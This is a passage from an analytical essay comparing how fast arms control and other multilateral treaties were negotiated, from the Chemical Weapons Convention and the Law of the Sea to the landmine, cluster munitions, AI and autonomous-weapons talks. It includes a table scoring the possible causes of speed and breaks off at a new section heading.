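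The American draft of 1984 gave a challenged state 48 hours' notice of an inspection and no right to refuse it. This rule covered government facilities, while a separate article let states refuse inspections elsewhere, because the US Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. Critics noticed that a country whose chemical plants all belonged to the state would therefore be more exposed to inspection than the United States. In 1986 the Americans extended the rule to private plants that supplied a government, but the Soviet Union wanted it to cover all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad. The draft also sent inspection requests through a panel of five countries, including both superpowers. Most delegations objected that every party should be able to start an inspection.

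Soviet policy changed in steps. In 1982 the government accepted inspectors at the places where states would destroy their stockpiles, and in 1984 it agreed that they could stay there permanently. In early 1987 it agreed to reveal the locations of its stockpiles once the treaty was in force, and admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. Britain had meanwhile suggested a compromise that would let a challenged state offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors take samples around a building. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory challenge inspections. His government soon endorsed the American rule, which was stricter than the British compromise. Bernauer attributes the change mainly to developments inside the Soviet Union and its allies.

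More than two years later, the rolling text still had no agreed article on challenge inspection, which suggests that the superpowers' dispute had not been the only obstacle. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China worried that governments would use challenges to embarrass or spy on one another. Delegations discussed making the accuser pay if inspectors found nothing, compensating the victims of frivolous requests, and limiting how many inspections a country could demand.

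Delegations also disagreed about what should happen if a government offered partial access and the accuser was not satisfied. Western and Soviet-bloc delegations generally thought the inspectors should then get full access. Others wanted to leave the decision to the inspection team or to the executive council of the new organisation. Delegations had a similar dispute over who should decide whether a state had broken the treaty. Many Western and Soviet-bloc delegations thought the accuser should decide. India feared that two governments might agree, for political reasons, to overlook a real violation, which would endanger everyone else.

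The United States itself became more cautious. In July 1991 it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a version that gave the host more time and more ways to protect secrets. The final treaty lets the executive council stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request. Otherwise, the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and can negotiate over what they see there. These terms are considerably weaker than the rule both superpowers had endorsed in 1987.

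### Declarations by the chemical industry

Several chemicals needed for weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. The treaty therefore had to cover commercial factories, which none of the three fast treaties did.

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to ban the commercial production of a whole family of phosphorus compounds that can be used to make nerve agents. Western governments replied that this would interfere too much with legitimate business. In 1985, Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups by risk, with stricter rules for the more dangerous groups. The committee adopted this approach, and by the end of 1989 it had the outline that Bernauer describes.

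| List | Risk to the treaty | Civilian use | Controls in the 1989 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Very high | None or very small | Declarations, inspections and limits on production |
| Schedule 2 | High | Small to large | Declarations and inspections |
| Schedule 3 | Moderate | Large to very large | Declarations, with inspections still undecided |

Negotiators agreed on the outline more easily than on the details. They had to decide which list each chemical belonged on, and how much of it a factory could make or use before the owner had to report it. They also had to find a way to cover factories that could make weapons but did not handle any listed chemical. Companies feared that inspectors would take production plans, process designs and customer lists, so the committee produced an annex on confidentiality, which included rules for storing data and dealing with leaks.

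Western chemical companies became heavily involved only in 1986 and 1987, when a treaty began to look likely. The main American trade association endorsed the convention in October 1987, though it opposed any expansion of the planned inspections. Governments then tested the inspection procedures at their own plants in 1988 and 1989. Some inspectors had trouble telling which part of a plant to inspect, especially where the same equipment made several products, so negotiators had to revise their model agreements.

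Much of this slow work was technical, and closer relations between Washington and Moscow could not have replaced it. By June 1992 the committee had still not settled how to inspect unlisted chemical production, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in which the committee's chairman defended his compromises.

### Who would destroy what, and when

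Negotiators had agreed since the late 1970s that states should have ten years to destroy their stockpiles, but the order of destruction was difficult to settle. The rolling text required each state to destroy at least one ninth of its stock in each of nine annual periods, which favoured countries with large stocks. A country that started with 2,000 tons would have fewer than 900 left after five years, while a country that started with 50,000 tons, the size the Soviet Union gave for its own stockpile, would still have more than 5,500 after eight.

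France thought this would leave smaller powers exposed. In 1987 it proposed that any party could keep or build a "security stockpile" of about 1,000 to 2,000 tons until the last two years. Nearly every other delegation objected that a treaty banning chemical weapons would then allow countries to make new ones, and France withdrew the idea in 1988. West Germany and Italy suggested instead that the largest owners cut their stocks to an agreed level in the first five years, before anyone else had to start.

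Either way, negotiators needed to compare stockpiles of different poisons. China proposed multiplying the weight of each agent by a measure of its toxicity. Belgium wanted to convert lethal agents into an equivalent weight of mustard gas. Mongolia considered such formulas too complicated and preferred to compare weights within broad categories. The discussion was rather abstract because only the two superpowers admitted to having chemical weapons. Western estimates of the Soviet stock had gone as high as 700,000 tons, although the United States had reportedly cut its estimate to about 50,000 by the end of 1989.

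The superpowers also negotiated bilaterally again. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their weapons and check it through inspections. In 1990 they signed an accord to stop production, begin destroying their stocks in 1992 and hold no more than 5,000 tons each by 2002. The accord never entered into force. NACWC reasonably describes it as a sign that the two were willing to work together, but it did not resolve the dispute in Geneva.

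The main remaining problem there was an American condition. President George H. W. Bush had told the General Assembly in September 1989 that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons within eight years of the convention's entry into force if the Soviet Union joined. It would give up the last 2 percent only when every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. His government also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. For a time it reportedly considered continuing to produce binary weapons after the treaty was in force. In these weapons, two less dangerous chemicals mix to form a nerve agent.

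In May 1991, Bush called for a finished treaty within a year and dropped the demands for a reserve and a right of retaliation, which meant the ban could now apply to every country in the same way. NACWC puts the change in 1992, but the committee chairman's note dates the compromises on the treaty's basic obligations to the summer of 1991.

In February 1992 Russia, which had inherited the Soviet stockpile, told the Conference on Disarmament that it might not be able to destroy the weapons in ten years. The Soviet Union had built a destruction plant near Chapayevsk, on the Volga, but residents objected on environmental grounds and the government decided to use the plant for training instead. The conference's chairman sent Moscow a list of questions and had no answers by late June. His draft kept the ten-year deadline but let states begin destroying their weapons later and more slowly. A state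 that still expected to miss the deadline could ask all the parties for an extension.

### Finishing the text in 1992

In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament told its Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons to reach a final agreement that year. The chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, produced a working paper on 18 May, a full draft on 22 June and a revised draft on 10 August, according to the conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). For most subjects he could write down what delegations had already agreed. For the rest he chose compromises he thought they would accept. The conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which contains the June draft and its supporting material, runs to 261 pages.

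Other states also pressed for changes during these months. On 4 June about a dozen, including China, India, Iran, Egypt and Mexico, submitted eight papers of amendments. Their proposals shaped a ban on using riot-control agents as a method of warfare. Delegations came close to consensus on that ban only in the last week before the June draft. In July, fourteen states jointly proposed further amendments.

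The most important late dispute was about trade. Since 1985 a group of Western and neutral countries, known as the Australia Group, had coordinated controls on exports of chemicals that could be used in weapons. Developing countries considered the controls discriminatory and wanted them lifted for states that joined the treaty. On 6 August the group promised to review its controls, aiming to remove them for parties that complied fully. NACWC calls the treaty's article on economic development, which dealt with this question, probably the key to broad support. Mexico, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran and Cuba recorded their own statements or comments on 21 August, but no member blocked the text, and the conference adopted it on 3 September.

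Historians often point to the Iran–Iraq War as a reason for the faster pace. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, an online course text, says that talks intensified after the American draft of 1984 and sped up later in the decade because of the war. Photographs of Iraq's gas attack on Kurdish civilians at Halabja in March 1988 increased the pressure on governments. But UN experts had confirmed the use of chemical weapons four years earlier, so public horror alone did not produce a quick treaty. Bennett credits the convention with "flawless timing", meaning that political conditions were right when the text was ready.

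The work took another five years after Moscow accepted compulsory inspections in August 1987, which suggests that the subject was slow even without a superpower deadlock. Less than sixteen months of that came after Washington gave up its last major reservation in May 1991, which is close to the time other states needed to finish the seabed and environmental texts. I give more weight to the five years, because the sixteen months depended on seven years of work on the rolling text and on lists, annexes and trial inspections that had little to do with the American reservation.

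### The law of the sea: starting without a draft

Governments had written earlier law of the sea treaties fairly quickly. A UN conference in 1958 adopted four conventions in about nine weeks. According to the chronology *The UN convention on the Law of the Sea*, it worked from drafts by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. But the conference did not settle how far a country's territorial sea extended, and neither did a second conference in 1960, where the leading proposal fell one vote short. Many countries that became independent around that time had no part in either conference and saw no reason to accept the results.

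Arvid Pardo's speech of November 1967 added a new subject, the minerals of the deep ocean floor. Parts of the floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo expected them to be extremely valuable and wanted them to be the common heritage of mankind, rather than the property of whichever countries could reach them first. In response, the General Assembly created a seabed committee, which grew from 35 members to 91 by 1971.

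On 17 December 1970 the Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the common heritage of mankind and that no state could claim it. The same day, it decided to call a conference on the law of the sea. Treves traces that decision to Pardo's initiative and wider changes in the international community and in how countries used the oceans. The conference's agenda was much broader than the one the superpowers had suggested in 1967.

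The seabed committee was supposed to prepare for the conference, but it never agreed on a draft. Its final report, in 1973, filled six volumes, and competing proposals took up much of the space. The conference spent its first session, in December 1973, on organisation. Delegates began discussing the substance in Caracas in the summer of 1974, and after ten weeks they still had no common text.

### Consensus and the single negotiating texts

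Unlike the disarmament body in Geneva, the conference could vote, but its rules made voting difficult. The president could first postpone a vote for up to ten days while delegations kept looking for agreement. The conference then had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts at consensus. To pass, a proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast, including votes from a majority of the states taking part in the session.

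This caution was practical. Developing countries had enough votes to win on almost any subject, but rules on navigation would be of little use if the main naval powers rejected them, and a mining system would need the countries with the money and technology to mine. The superpowers insisted on consensus because they expected to be outvoted.

In 1975 the conference asked the chairmen of its three main committees to each draft a text on their own responsibility. The chairmen handed out the results at the end of the Geneva session as an "informal single negotiating text" that committed nobody. At Caracas any delegation could add another alternative, but now a delegation that disliked an article had to win support for changing it.

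The chairmen revised their texts in 1976, and in 1977 the conference's leaders combined them into a single document. Some delegations complained that a chairman could insert his own preferences, so from 1978 the leaders could make a revision only if it had wide support in the full conference and improved the chances of consensus. This rule made the text more reliable but slower to change. The text went through two more years of revisions before the conference called it a draft convention.

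### The package deal in practice

The superpowers' main shared interest was in straits. Many coastal states wanted to extend their territorial seas from 3 miles to 12, which would put more than a hundred straits inside national waters. The traditional rule in such waters was innocent passage, which requires submarines to surface and gives aircraft no right to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union would accept 12 miles only if their ships, submarines and aircraft could pass through the straits freely. Several states beside important straits, including Spain, objected.

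The two governments coordinated their positions and met privately with Britain, France and Japan. The 1975 text contained a new right of "transit passage" through straits, which gave both governments most of what they wanted, and later versions changed it little. In return, coastal states could expect control over fish and minerals up to 200 miles from shore.

Agreement between the superpowers might have nearly settled a separate treaty on navigation. But the package deal tied navigation to the other issues, and coastal and developing countries had a strong reason to keep it that way. The naval powers wanted passage through straits most, so agreeing to it early would have given away the best means of getting concessions on fishing or mining. Superpower agreement therefore led to favourable terms years before the treaty was concluded.

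Some countries claimed fishing zones before the Law of the Sea package was agreed. The United States passed a law in 1976 claiming control of fishing out to 200 miles, and the Soviet Union made a similar claim that December. Landlocked countries and those with short coastlines, which stood to lose from such zones, were still negotiating for a share of the fish.

### The dispute over seabed mining

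Mining was the hardest part of the package to agree on, although nobody had yet mined the nodules commercially. Developing countries wanted an international authority to do the mining itself, through a company called the Enterprise, and to share the proceeds. The United States and other industrial countries wanted the authority to do little more than issue licences to private or state companies.

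In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, backed a compromise called the parallel system. A company that wanted to mine would survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority would pick one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company would get the other. Since the company did not know which part it would get, it had reason to divide the area fairly. Kissinger also offered to help finance the Enterprise.

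This settled the principle but left most questions of money and power unresolved. Delegations had to decide how much companies would pay, whether they would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and who would control the authority's council. Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Canada, Chile, Zambia and Zaire, wanted limits on seabed production to protect their prices. In 1977 the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, condemned the new mining text as unacceptable, saying it had dropped compromises reached earlier in the session.

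Congress also put pressure on the negotiations. In July 1978 the House voted 312 to 80 for a bill to let American companies mine without a treaty, and Congress passed a similar law in 1980. That August, delegations finally agreed on how the council would vote, with the most sensitive decisions requiring consensus. Many of them expected to finish in 1981.

They did not, because in March 1981 President Ronald Reagan's new administration announced that it would review the whole draft and replaced the leaders of the American delegation. *The Draft Convention on the Law of the Sea*, an appeal Borgese wrote after that spring's session, reports that technical work continued but that the announcement had paralysed the conference politically. The other delegations could have gone ahead, but most were unwilling to do so without the country that had the largest navy and some of the most advanced mining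 companies.

The Americans returned in 1982 with a long list of amendments to the mining rules. A group of smaller industrial countries tried to find a compromise, and the conference made some concessions, including guaranteed access for companies that had already invested in exploration. The United States considered these insufficient and asked for a vote.

On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, for different reasons. In a book review, *Environmental Protection and the United Nations Convention*, Guruswamy calls the conference the greatest diplomatic one in modern history but notes that it did not end in "absolute triumph". In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021) argues that the law of the sea has kept developing partly because it has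 avoided forums that can decide only by consensus. The 1982 vote fits that argument, since in Geneva a single objection could have stopped the text.

The Reagan administration's review and its aftermath account for about a year of the delay. Many groups of states spent most of the earlier years bargaining over a very large package, and the superpowers had no joint position that could have ended the bargaining. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote, partly because it thought the terms for early investors favoured American companies.

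## Other treaties that separate the possible causes of speed

The three fast treaties differed from the two slow ones in so many ways that the five records alone cannot show what made them fast. There are at least seven possible causes. Few governments could delay the fast treaties, and the superpowers settled the main terms in a joint draft or something close to one. Verification was light, states gave up little, and there were no resources to divide. For the Outer Space Treaty, governments had also agreed on the principles beforehand, and the approaching Moon landings gave them a deadline.

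Other negotiations had only some of these features. The most useful comparisons are between talks that were alike in most respects and ended differently.

### The test ban and the biological weapons ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote it in ten days, after eight years of trying to agree on how to stop nuclear tests. The State Department's account, reproduced in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, dates the first talks to May 1955, a year after fallout from an American test at Bikini atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

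Those earlier talks were slow even though only three governments took part. The three powers met 353 times in Geneva before the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. They disagreed mainly about inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960 it suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

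On 2 July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, saw "no use arguing point", according to the U.S. Department of State's *338. Editorial Note*. He and his British colleague said they would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

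This is good evidence that verification had been holding up the talks, because the countries and their leaders were the same before and after the change. But dropping inspections was not enough. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests, and the Soviet Union had refused it. Soviet policy then changed for reasons that had little to do with the text. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both the American and Soviet governments, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a popular treaty that would isolate China, which would not sign. The limited ban took about eleven months, counted from the 1962 proposal.

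The Biological Weapons Convention followed a similar course. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone on 10 July 1969, and in November President Nixon renounced them without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union insisted until 30 March 1971 on a treaty that also covered chemical weapons. The superpowers then produced identical drafts in only four months, and the Geneva committee finished the text on 28 September, according to UNODA. The General Assembly endorsed it by 110 votes to none.

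Negotiators took another 21 years to finish a treaty on chemical weapons, which American officials had expected to need much stricter verification. The biological treaty has no inspections. Its text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, allows a party that suspects a violation to complain to the Security Council, much as the Seabed Treaty does.

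In both cases, governments finished quickly after removing the part of the subject that needed strict verification. Negotiators told Bennett that verification was perhaps the hardest single element of an arms control treaty. Bennett adds that leaving it out makes a treaty much easier to negotiate but less effective.

### Strategic arms: two governments, many years

Treaties between just two governments can be slow to negotiate, so the number of governments does not by itself determine the pace. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated several strategic arms treaties, which limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. They reached their first agreements fairly quickly, between November 1969 and May 1972. But SALT II took from November 1972 to June 1979, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took from June 1982 to July 1991, slightly longer than the 160-state law of the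 sea conference.

These treaties covered the weapons both governments relied on most. Negotiators had to decide which missiles and aircraft counted, how many warheads to assign to each, and how to treat new models. START also required on-site inspections and large exchanges of data. Only two governments were negotiating, but agreement still took years because a mistake could have left one of them at a disadvantage.

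New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, complicates this explanation. It also provided for on-site inspections, but the two governments negotiated it in about a year. They could adapt the definitions and inspection procedures of the 1991 treaty, which they had used for fifteen years, and that treaty's expiry in December 2009 gave them a deadline. They missed it by only four months. This suggests that strict verification slows talks mainly when negotiators have to invent it. One treaty between two experienced partners is weak evidence for a general rule, but the chemical weapons talks also support it, since negotiators spent much of their time designing lists and inspections that nobody had tried before.

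### A joint draft that failed

In July 1979 the superpowers gave the Geneva committee a joint proposal for a ban on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. As in their successful approach to environmental modification, they had settled the terms privately, and no country was known to have such weapons. Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke, in *Negotiating the Draft Radiological Weapons Convention*, write that the superpowers cooperated because they both wanted to stop the spread of these weapons and hoped that success would help more ambitious arms control. Kostenko (2020), in *Radiological Weapons (Excerpts from the History of Ban Talks)*, writes that the careful preparation led people to expect the committee to finish quickly.

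The committee never finished its work. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), a background paper by a former secretary of the Conference on Disarmament, describes how the scope of the talks grew. In 1980 every delegation was ready to negotiate, and the joint proposal seemed a suitable basis. But some delegations wanted to ban every weapon that uses radiation, and others wanted the treaty to include commitments on nuclear disarmament. Sweden wanted it to cover deliberate attacks on nuclear installations, which could also release radioactive material.

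In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The attack made Sweden's proposal more urgent to its supporters, while opponents warned that adding it would prolong the talks. The committee discussed the two subjects separately in 1982 and 1983, together from 1984 to 1986, and separately again from 1987. It made no substantive progress in 1989. According to a chronology by Kobyakov, the conference last set up the committee in 1992.

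Four years before the joint proposal, the same two governments had taken their draft on environmental modification through the Geneva body in thirteen months. One important difference by 1980 was that they no longer chaired the body, so they had less control over what the other members discussed. Relations between the two governments also collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so procedure was not the only obstacle. But most of the recorded disputes were over what other states wanted to add, and better relations between Washington and Moscow would not have settled those.

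The weapon's low importance did not help the negotiations either. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, notes that several delegations gave the subject low priority because they did not know whether any state had a serious radiological programme. A country that would give up little under a treaty may also have little reason to compromise to get one.

### Bans that the major powers did not lead

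Governments have also written treaties quickly without the superpowers. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Austria supplied a draft, and delegations completed the text in Oslo in under three weeks in September 1997. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. The other states refused, and 122 governments signed the treaty that December without the United States, Russia or China.

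The ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, allows a closer comparison because governments tried to negotiate it in two places. In October 2006 a group of states asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but did not get one. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban on 30 May 2008. The parties to the older convention kept working on weaker rules and rejected them in 2011, as Kravik records.

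Both forums covered the same subject, with many of the same delegations. The main difference was that a government that disliked the ban could not stop it in the talks that Norway started. It could only stay away, as the United States, Russia and China did. The ban was quick partly because governments that might have delayed it were not bound by it. This leaves a large gap in its coverage, because non-members are the main users of the weapon.

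The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident shows that a large group working by consensus can draft a treaty very quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government waited two days to announce it. Experts from about 60 countries met at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna in July and agreed on a text in four weeks. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it entered into force a month later.

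The accident prompted governments to act that summer, but the convention was also easy to draft. The experts could work from guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that the agency had published in 1985. The convention requires a state to tell others when an accident may spread radiation across borders, but it lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons and sets no safety standards for reactors. The Soviet Union had the most reason to object, but it was in favour, as its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called in May for faster warnings.

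### Resources to divide

The committee that wrote the Outer Space Treaty in 1966 started on an agreement about the Moon a few years later. Argentina submitted a draft in 1970 and the Soviet Union another in 1971, but the General Assembly did not adopt the Moon Agreement until December 1979. Delegations disagreed about whether it should cover other celestial bodies and how much states should announce about their missions. The hardest question was who would benefit from minerals. Developing countries wanted the agreement to call them the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that was also delaying the law of the sea conference, and the Soviet Union resisted that wording until 1979.

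Nobody was close to mining the Moon, so no government was giving up a working industry. Verification was no stricter than in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The delay therefore seems to have come mainly from the change of subject, from weapons and territory to resources, although the superpowers' disagreement over the phrase "common heritage" contributed. No major space power has joined the Moon Agreement.

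The high-seas biodiversity treaty had the same difficulty. The General Assembly created a working group on marine life beyond national waters in 2004. In 2011 the group agreed to address four subjects as a package. One was how to share the benefits from genetic material collected at sea, which companies may use in medicines or other products. A negotiating conference opened in September 2018 and adopted the treaty in June 2023. The pandemic accounts for about two of those years. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026.

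Governments had a stronger reason to finish the pandemic agreement quickly. The World Health Organization's members decided to negotiate it in December 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. They set a deadline of May 2024 and missed it by a year. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for giving drug companies quick access to samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. Members adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they hoped to finish by May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex.

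That outcome weakens the case that shocks speed up treaties. Bennett found that the overwhelming majority of successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or an imminent threat of one, but a study of successful treaties leaves out the disasters that led to no treaty. Nine years passed between the Bikini fallout and the test ban, and the attack on Iraq's reactor made the radiological talks harder by giving states another subject to argue about. A shock seems to help most when negotiators already have a limited text that they can finish.

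### Great powers and recent negotiations

Kravik, a lawyer in Norway's foreign ministry, examined recent treaty attempts in several fields to learn why governments now conclude so few. He finds some evidence that this is because existing treaties already cover most subjects, but he also finds that states still regularly seek new ones. He thinks the main constraint is that the traditional great powers can no longer negotiate new binding rules, because the influence of the United States and its allies has declined relative to other countries. He expects few treaties with real regulatory effect until great-power competition ends or settles into a new form of cooperation.

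A joint draft does not help if another great power rejects it. Russia and China submitted a draft treaty on weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008, but the United States opposed it and the conference never negotiated it.

Events since 2021 support only part of Kravik's argument. Governments adopted the high-seas treaty although Russia distanced itself from the result, and they agreed on the pandemic text three months after the United States had left the talks. Kravik had expected the law of the sea to do better than other fields, arguing that its rights and duties fall fairly evenly on states, which lets weaker ones combine to move talks forward against great-power opposition. The pandemic agreement is harder to reconcile with his argument, unless its unfinished annex means that it does not yet regulate much. His article also concerns whether governments reach agreement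 at all, so it is less useful for judging how long a successful negotiation should take.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, took 29 months from the first meeting of its negotiating committee in April 2022 to signature in September 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, but not China or Russia. It commits parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The parties can exempt national security, and each decides how to apply the principles to private companies. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including three from Council members. The talks were quick for a group of that size, but many participants already had similar laws or plans, and the negotiators avoided the questions most likely to divide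 them.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone much more slowly. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them for more than ten years. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That would have been about as much meeting time as the UN's Legal Subcommittee spent on the Outer Space Treaty.

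On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but three weeks later the review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 parties instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

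Supporters of a ban could leave this forum and write their own treaty, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did. They might well finish in two years. But the United States and Russia want to keep developing these weapons, so the treaty would probably not bind two of the countries whose weapons most concern its supporters.

### Scoring the candidate causes

The table lists the main treaties and the comparison cases from fastest to slowest. "Few can block" means that only a few governments could hold up the text, either because few took part or because the others could go ahead without them. "Light verification" means no compulsory inspections. "Nothing to divide" means no major dispute over money, minerals or other benefits. "Part" marks a mixed case. The scores are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with several.

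| Negotiation | Time | Few can block | Joint draft | Light verification | Little given up | Nothing to divide | Principles agreed | Shock or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 5 months | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 9 months | part | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 11 months | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
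| New START | about 1 year | yes | n/a | no | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | yes | no | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Cluster munitions ban | 21 months | yes | no | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Seabed Treaty | 23 months | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 29 months | part | no | yes | yes | yes | part | no |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 33 months | part | yes | yes | part | yes | part | no |
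| Environmental Modification Convention | 34 months | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pandemic agreement | 39 months to adoption | no | no | yes | part | no | no | yes |
| High-seas treaty | 5 years | part | no | yes | part | no | part | no |
| SALT II | 6 years 7 months | yes | n/a | part | no | yes | part | part |
| Moon Agreement | about 9 years | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
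| Law of the Sea Convention | 9 years | no | no | part | no | no | no | no |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years 10 months | no | no | no | no | part | part | part |
| Radiological weapons | no treaty after 13 years | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | no |
| Autonomous weapons | no treaty after more than 10 years | no | no | undecided | no | yes | no | yes |

The clearest pattern is that negotiations took longer when the parties had resources to divide. All four with a serious dispute over benefits took more than three years to reach signature, and none of the ten faster ones had anything major to divide. Nine of those ten treaties also had light verification, and the exception, New START, could reuse an earlier treaty's inspection system.

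Limiting who can block a text also appears to speed up negotiations. Many governments had the power to delay in six of the eight slow or failed negotiations, compared with one of the ten fast ones. SALT II was an exception, taking two governments more than six years because they were limiting their most important weapons. Another was the accident convention, which about 60 governments finished in a summer because it required so little of them.

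Agreed principles and a shock or deadline seem to separate the very fast treaties from the fairly fast ones. The six treaties at the top of the table had both, and each took under two years. A deadline helped much less without agreed principles, as in the pandemic and autonomous weapons talks.

A joint superpower draft was neither necessary nor sufficient for speed. The landmine and accident treaties were drafted quickly without one, and the superpowers' joint draft on radiological weapons failed. Joint drafts probably helped in the seabed and environmental talks because they gave other states a limited text to amend, and the chairs wanted to keep it limited. If so, superpower leadership was one way to stop a negotiation from growing. Another was to invite only countries that already wanted a ban, as Canada and Norway did.

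These eighteen cases cannot settle which causes make drafting fast, because many of the causes occur together and the sample omits proposals that never reached negotiation. The evidence for favoring some causes over others comes mostly from close comparisons, such as the two attempts at a cluster munitions treaty, rather than from counting cases.

### Whether the fast treaties were quick because nobody wanted the weapons

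The fast treaties could have been quick mainly because they banned things that neither superpower wanted to do, with who led the talks making little difference. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Neither government had weapons on the Moon or missiles fixed to the seabed, and the United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty required it. Bennett found that successful arms control treaties generally cover weapons of limited military use compared with the alternatives, as did all ten in the study.

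But a weapon's limited military usefulness does not predict very well how quickly a treaty banning it will be drafted. Bennett counts chemical weapons among those of limited use because they can endanger the army that uses them and contaminate the battlefield, yet the treaty banning them took more than twelve years. The radiological case is even harder to explain. According to Zaleski, the Geneva committee endorsed the view in 1970 that radiological warfare had little practical significance. The committee received a joint draft of a ban in 1979 and still failed to produce a treaty, even though hardly anyone seemed to want the weapon.

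Some fast treaties also restricted things that governments wanted. Both superpowers had carried out large series of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, less than two years before they agreed to stop. Many of the countries that signed the landmine ban had mines in their arsenals and had to destroy them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It evidently wanted those weapons, and it could sign quickly because nobody would inspect its laboratories. Light verification therefore explains the speed of that treaty better than lack of interest in the weapons does.

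Negotiators also often lowered the stakes during the talks, whereas the low-stakes argument assumes they were fixed beforehand. Khrushchev's first choice in 1963 had been a ban on all nuclear tests, but the limited treaty let both sides keep testing underground. Likewise, the seabed treaty did not restrict American submarine detectors, and the outer space treaty did not restrict either superpower's military satellites.

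Low stakes therefore explain part of the speed. Every treaty in the table that demanded a large sacrifice from its main parties took at least six years. But in several of the fast cases, governments lowered the stakes by leaving out whatever one of them would not give up. A government that wants a quick treaty on a more important subject could try the same, but it might remove the part that made the treaty worth having.

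## Bargaining models and statistical studies of delay

The case comparisons suggest that talks slow down when many governments can block a text and when they have something valuable to divide. Bargaining theory offers reasons for both effects, and economists and political scientists have tested some of these reasons on samples of 88 to 198 agreements. They find that larger groups tend to take longer. The limited evidence on great powers does not show that their proposals become treaties faster than others.

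### Pairs and vetoes

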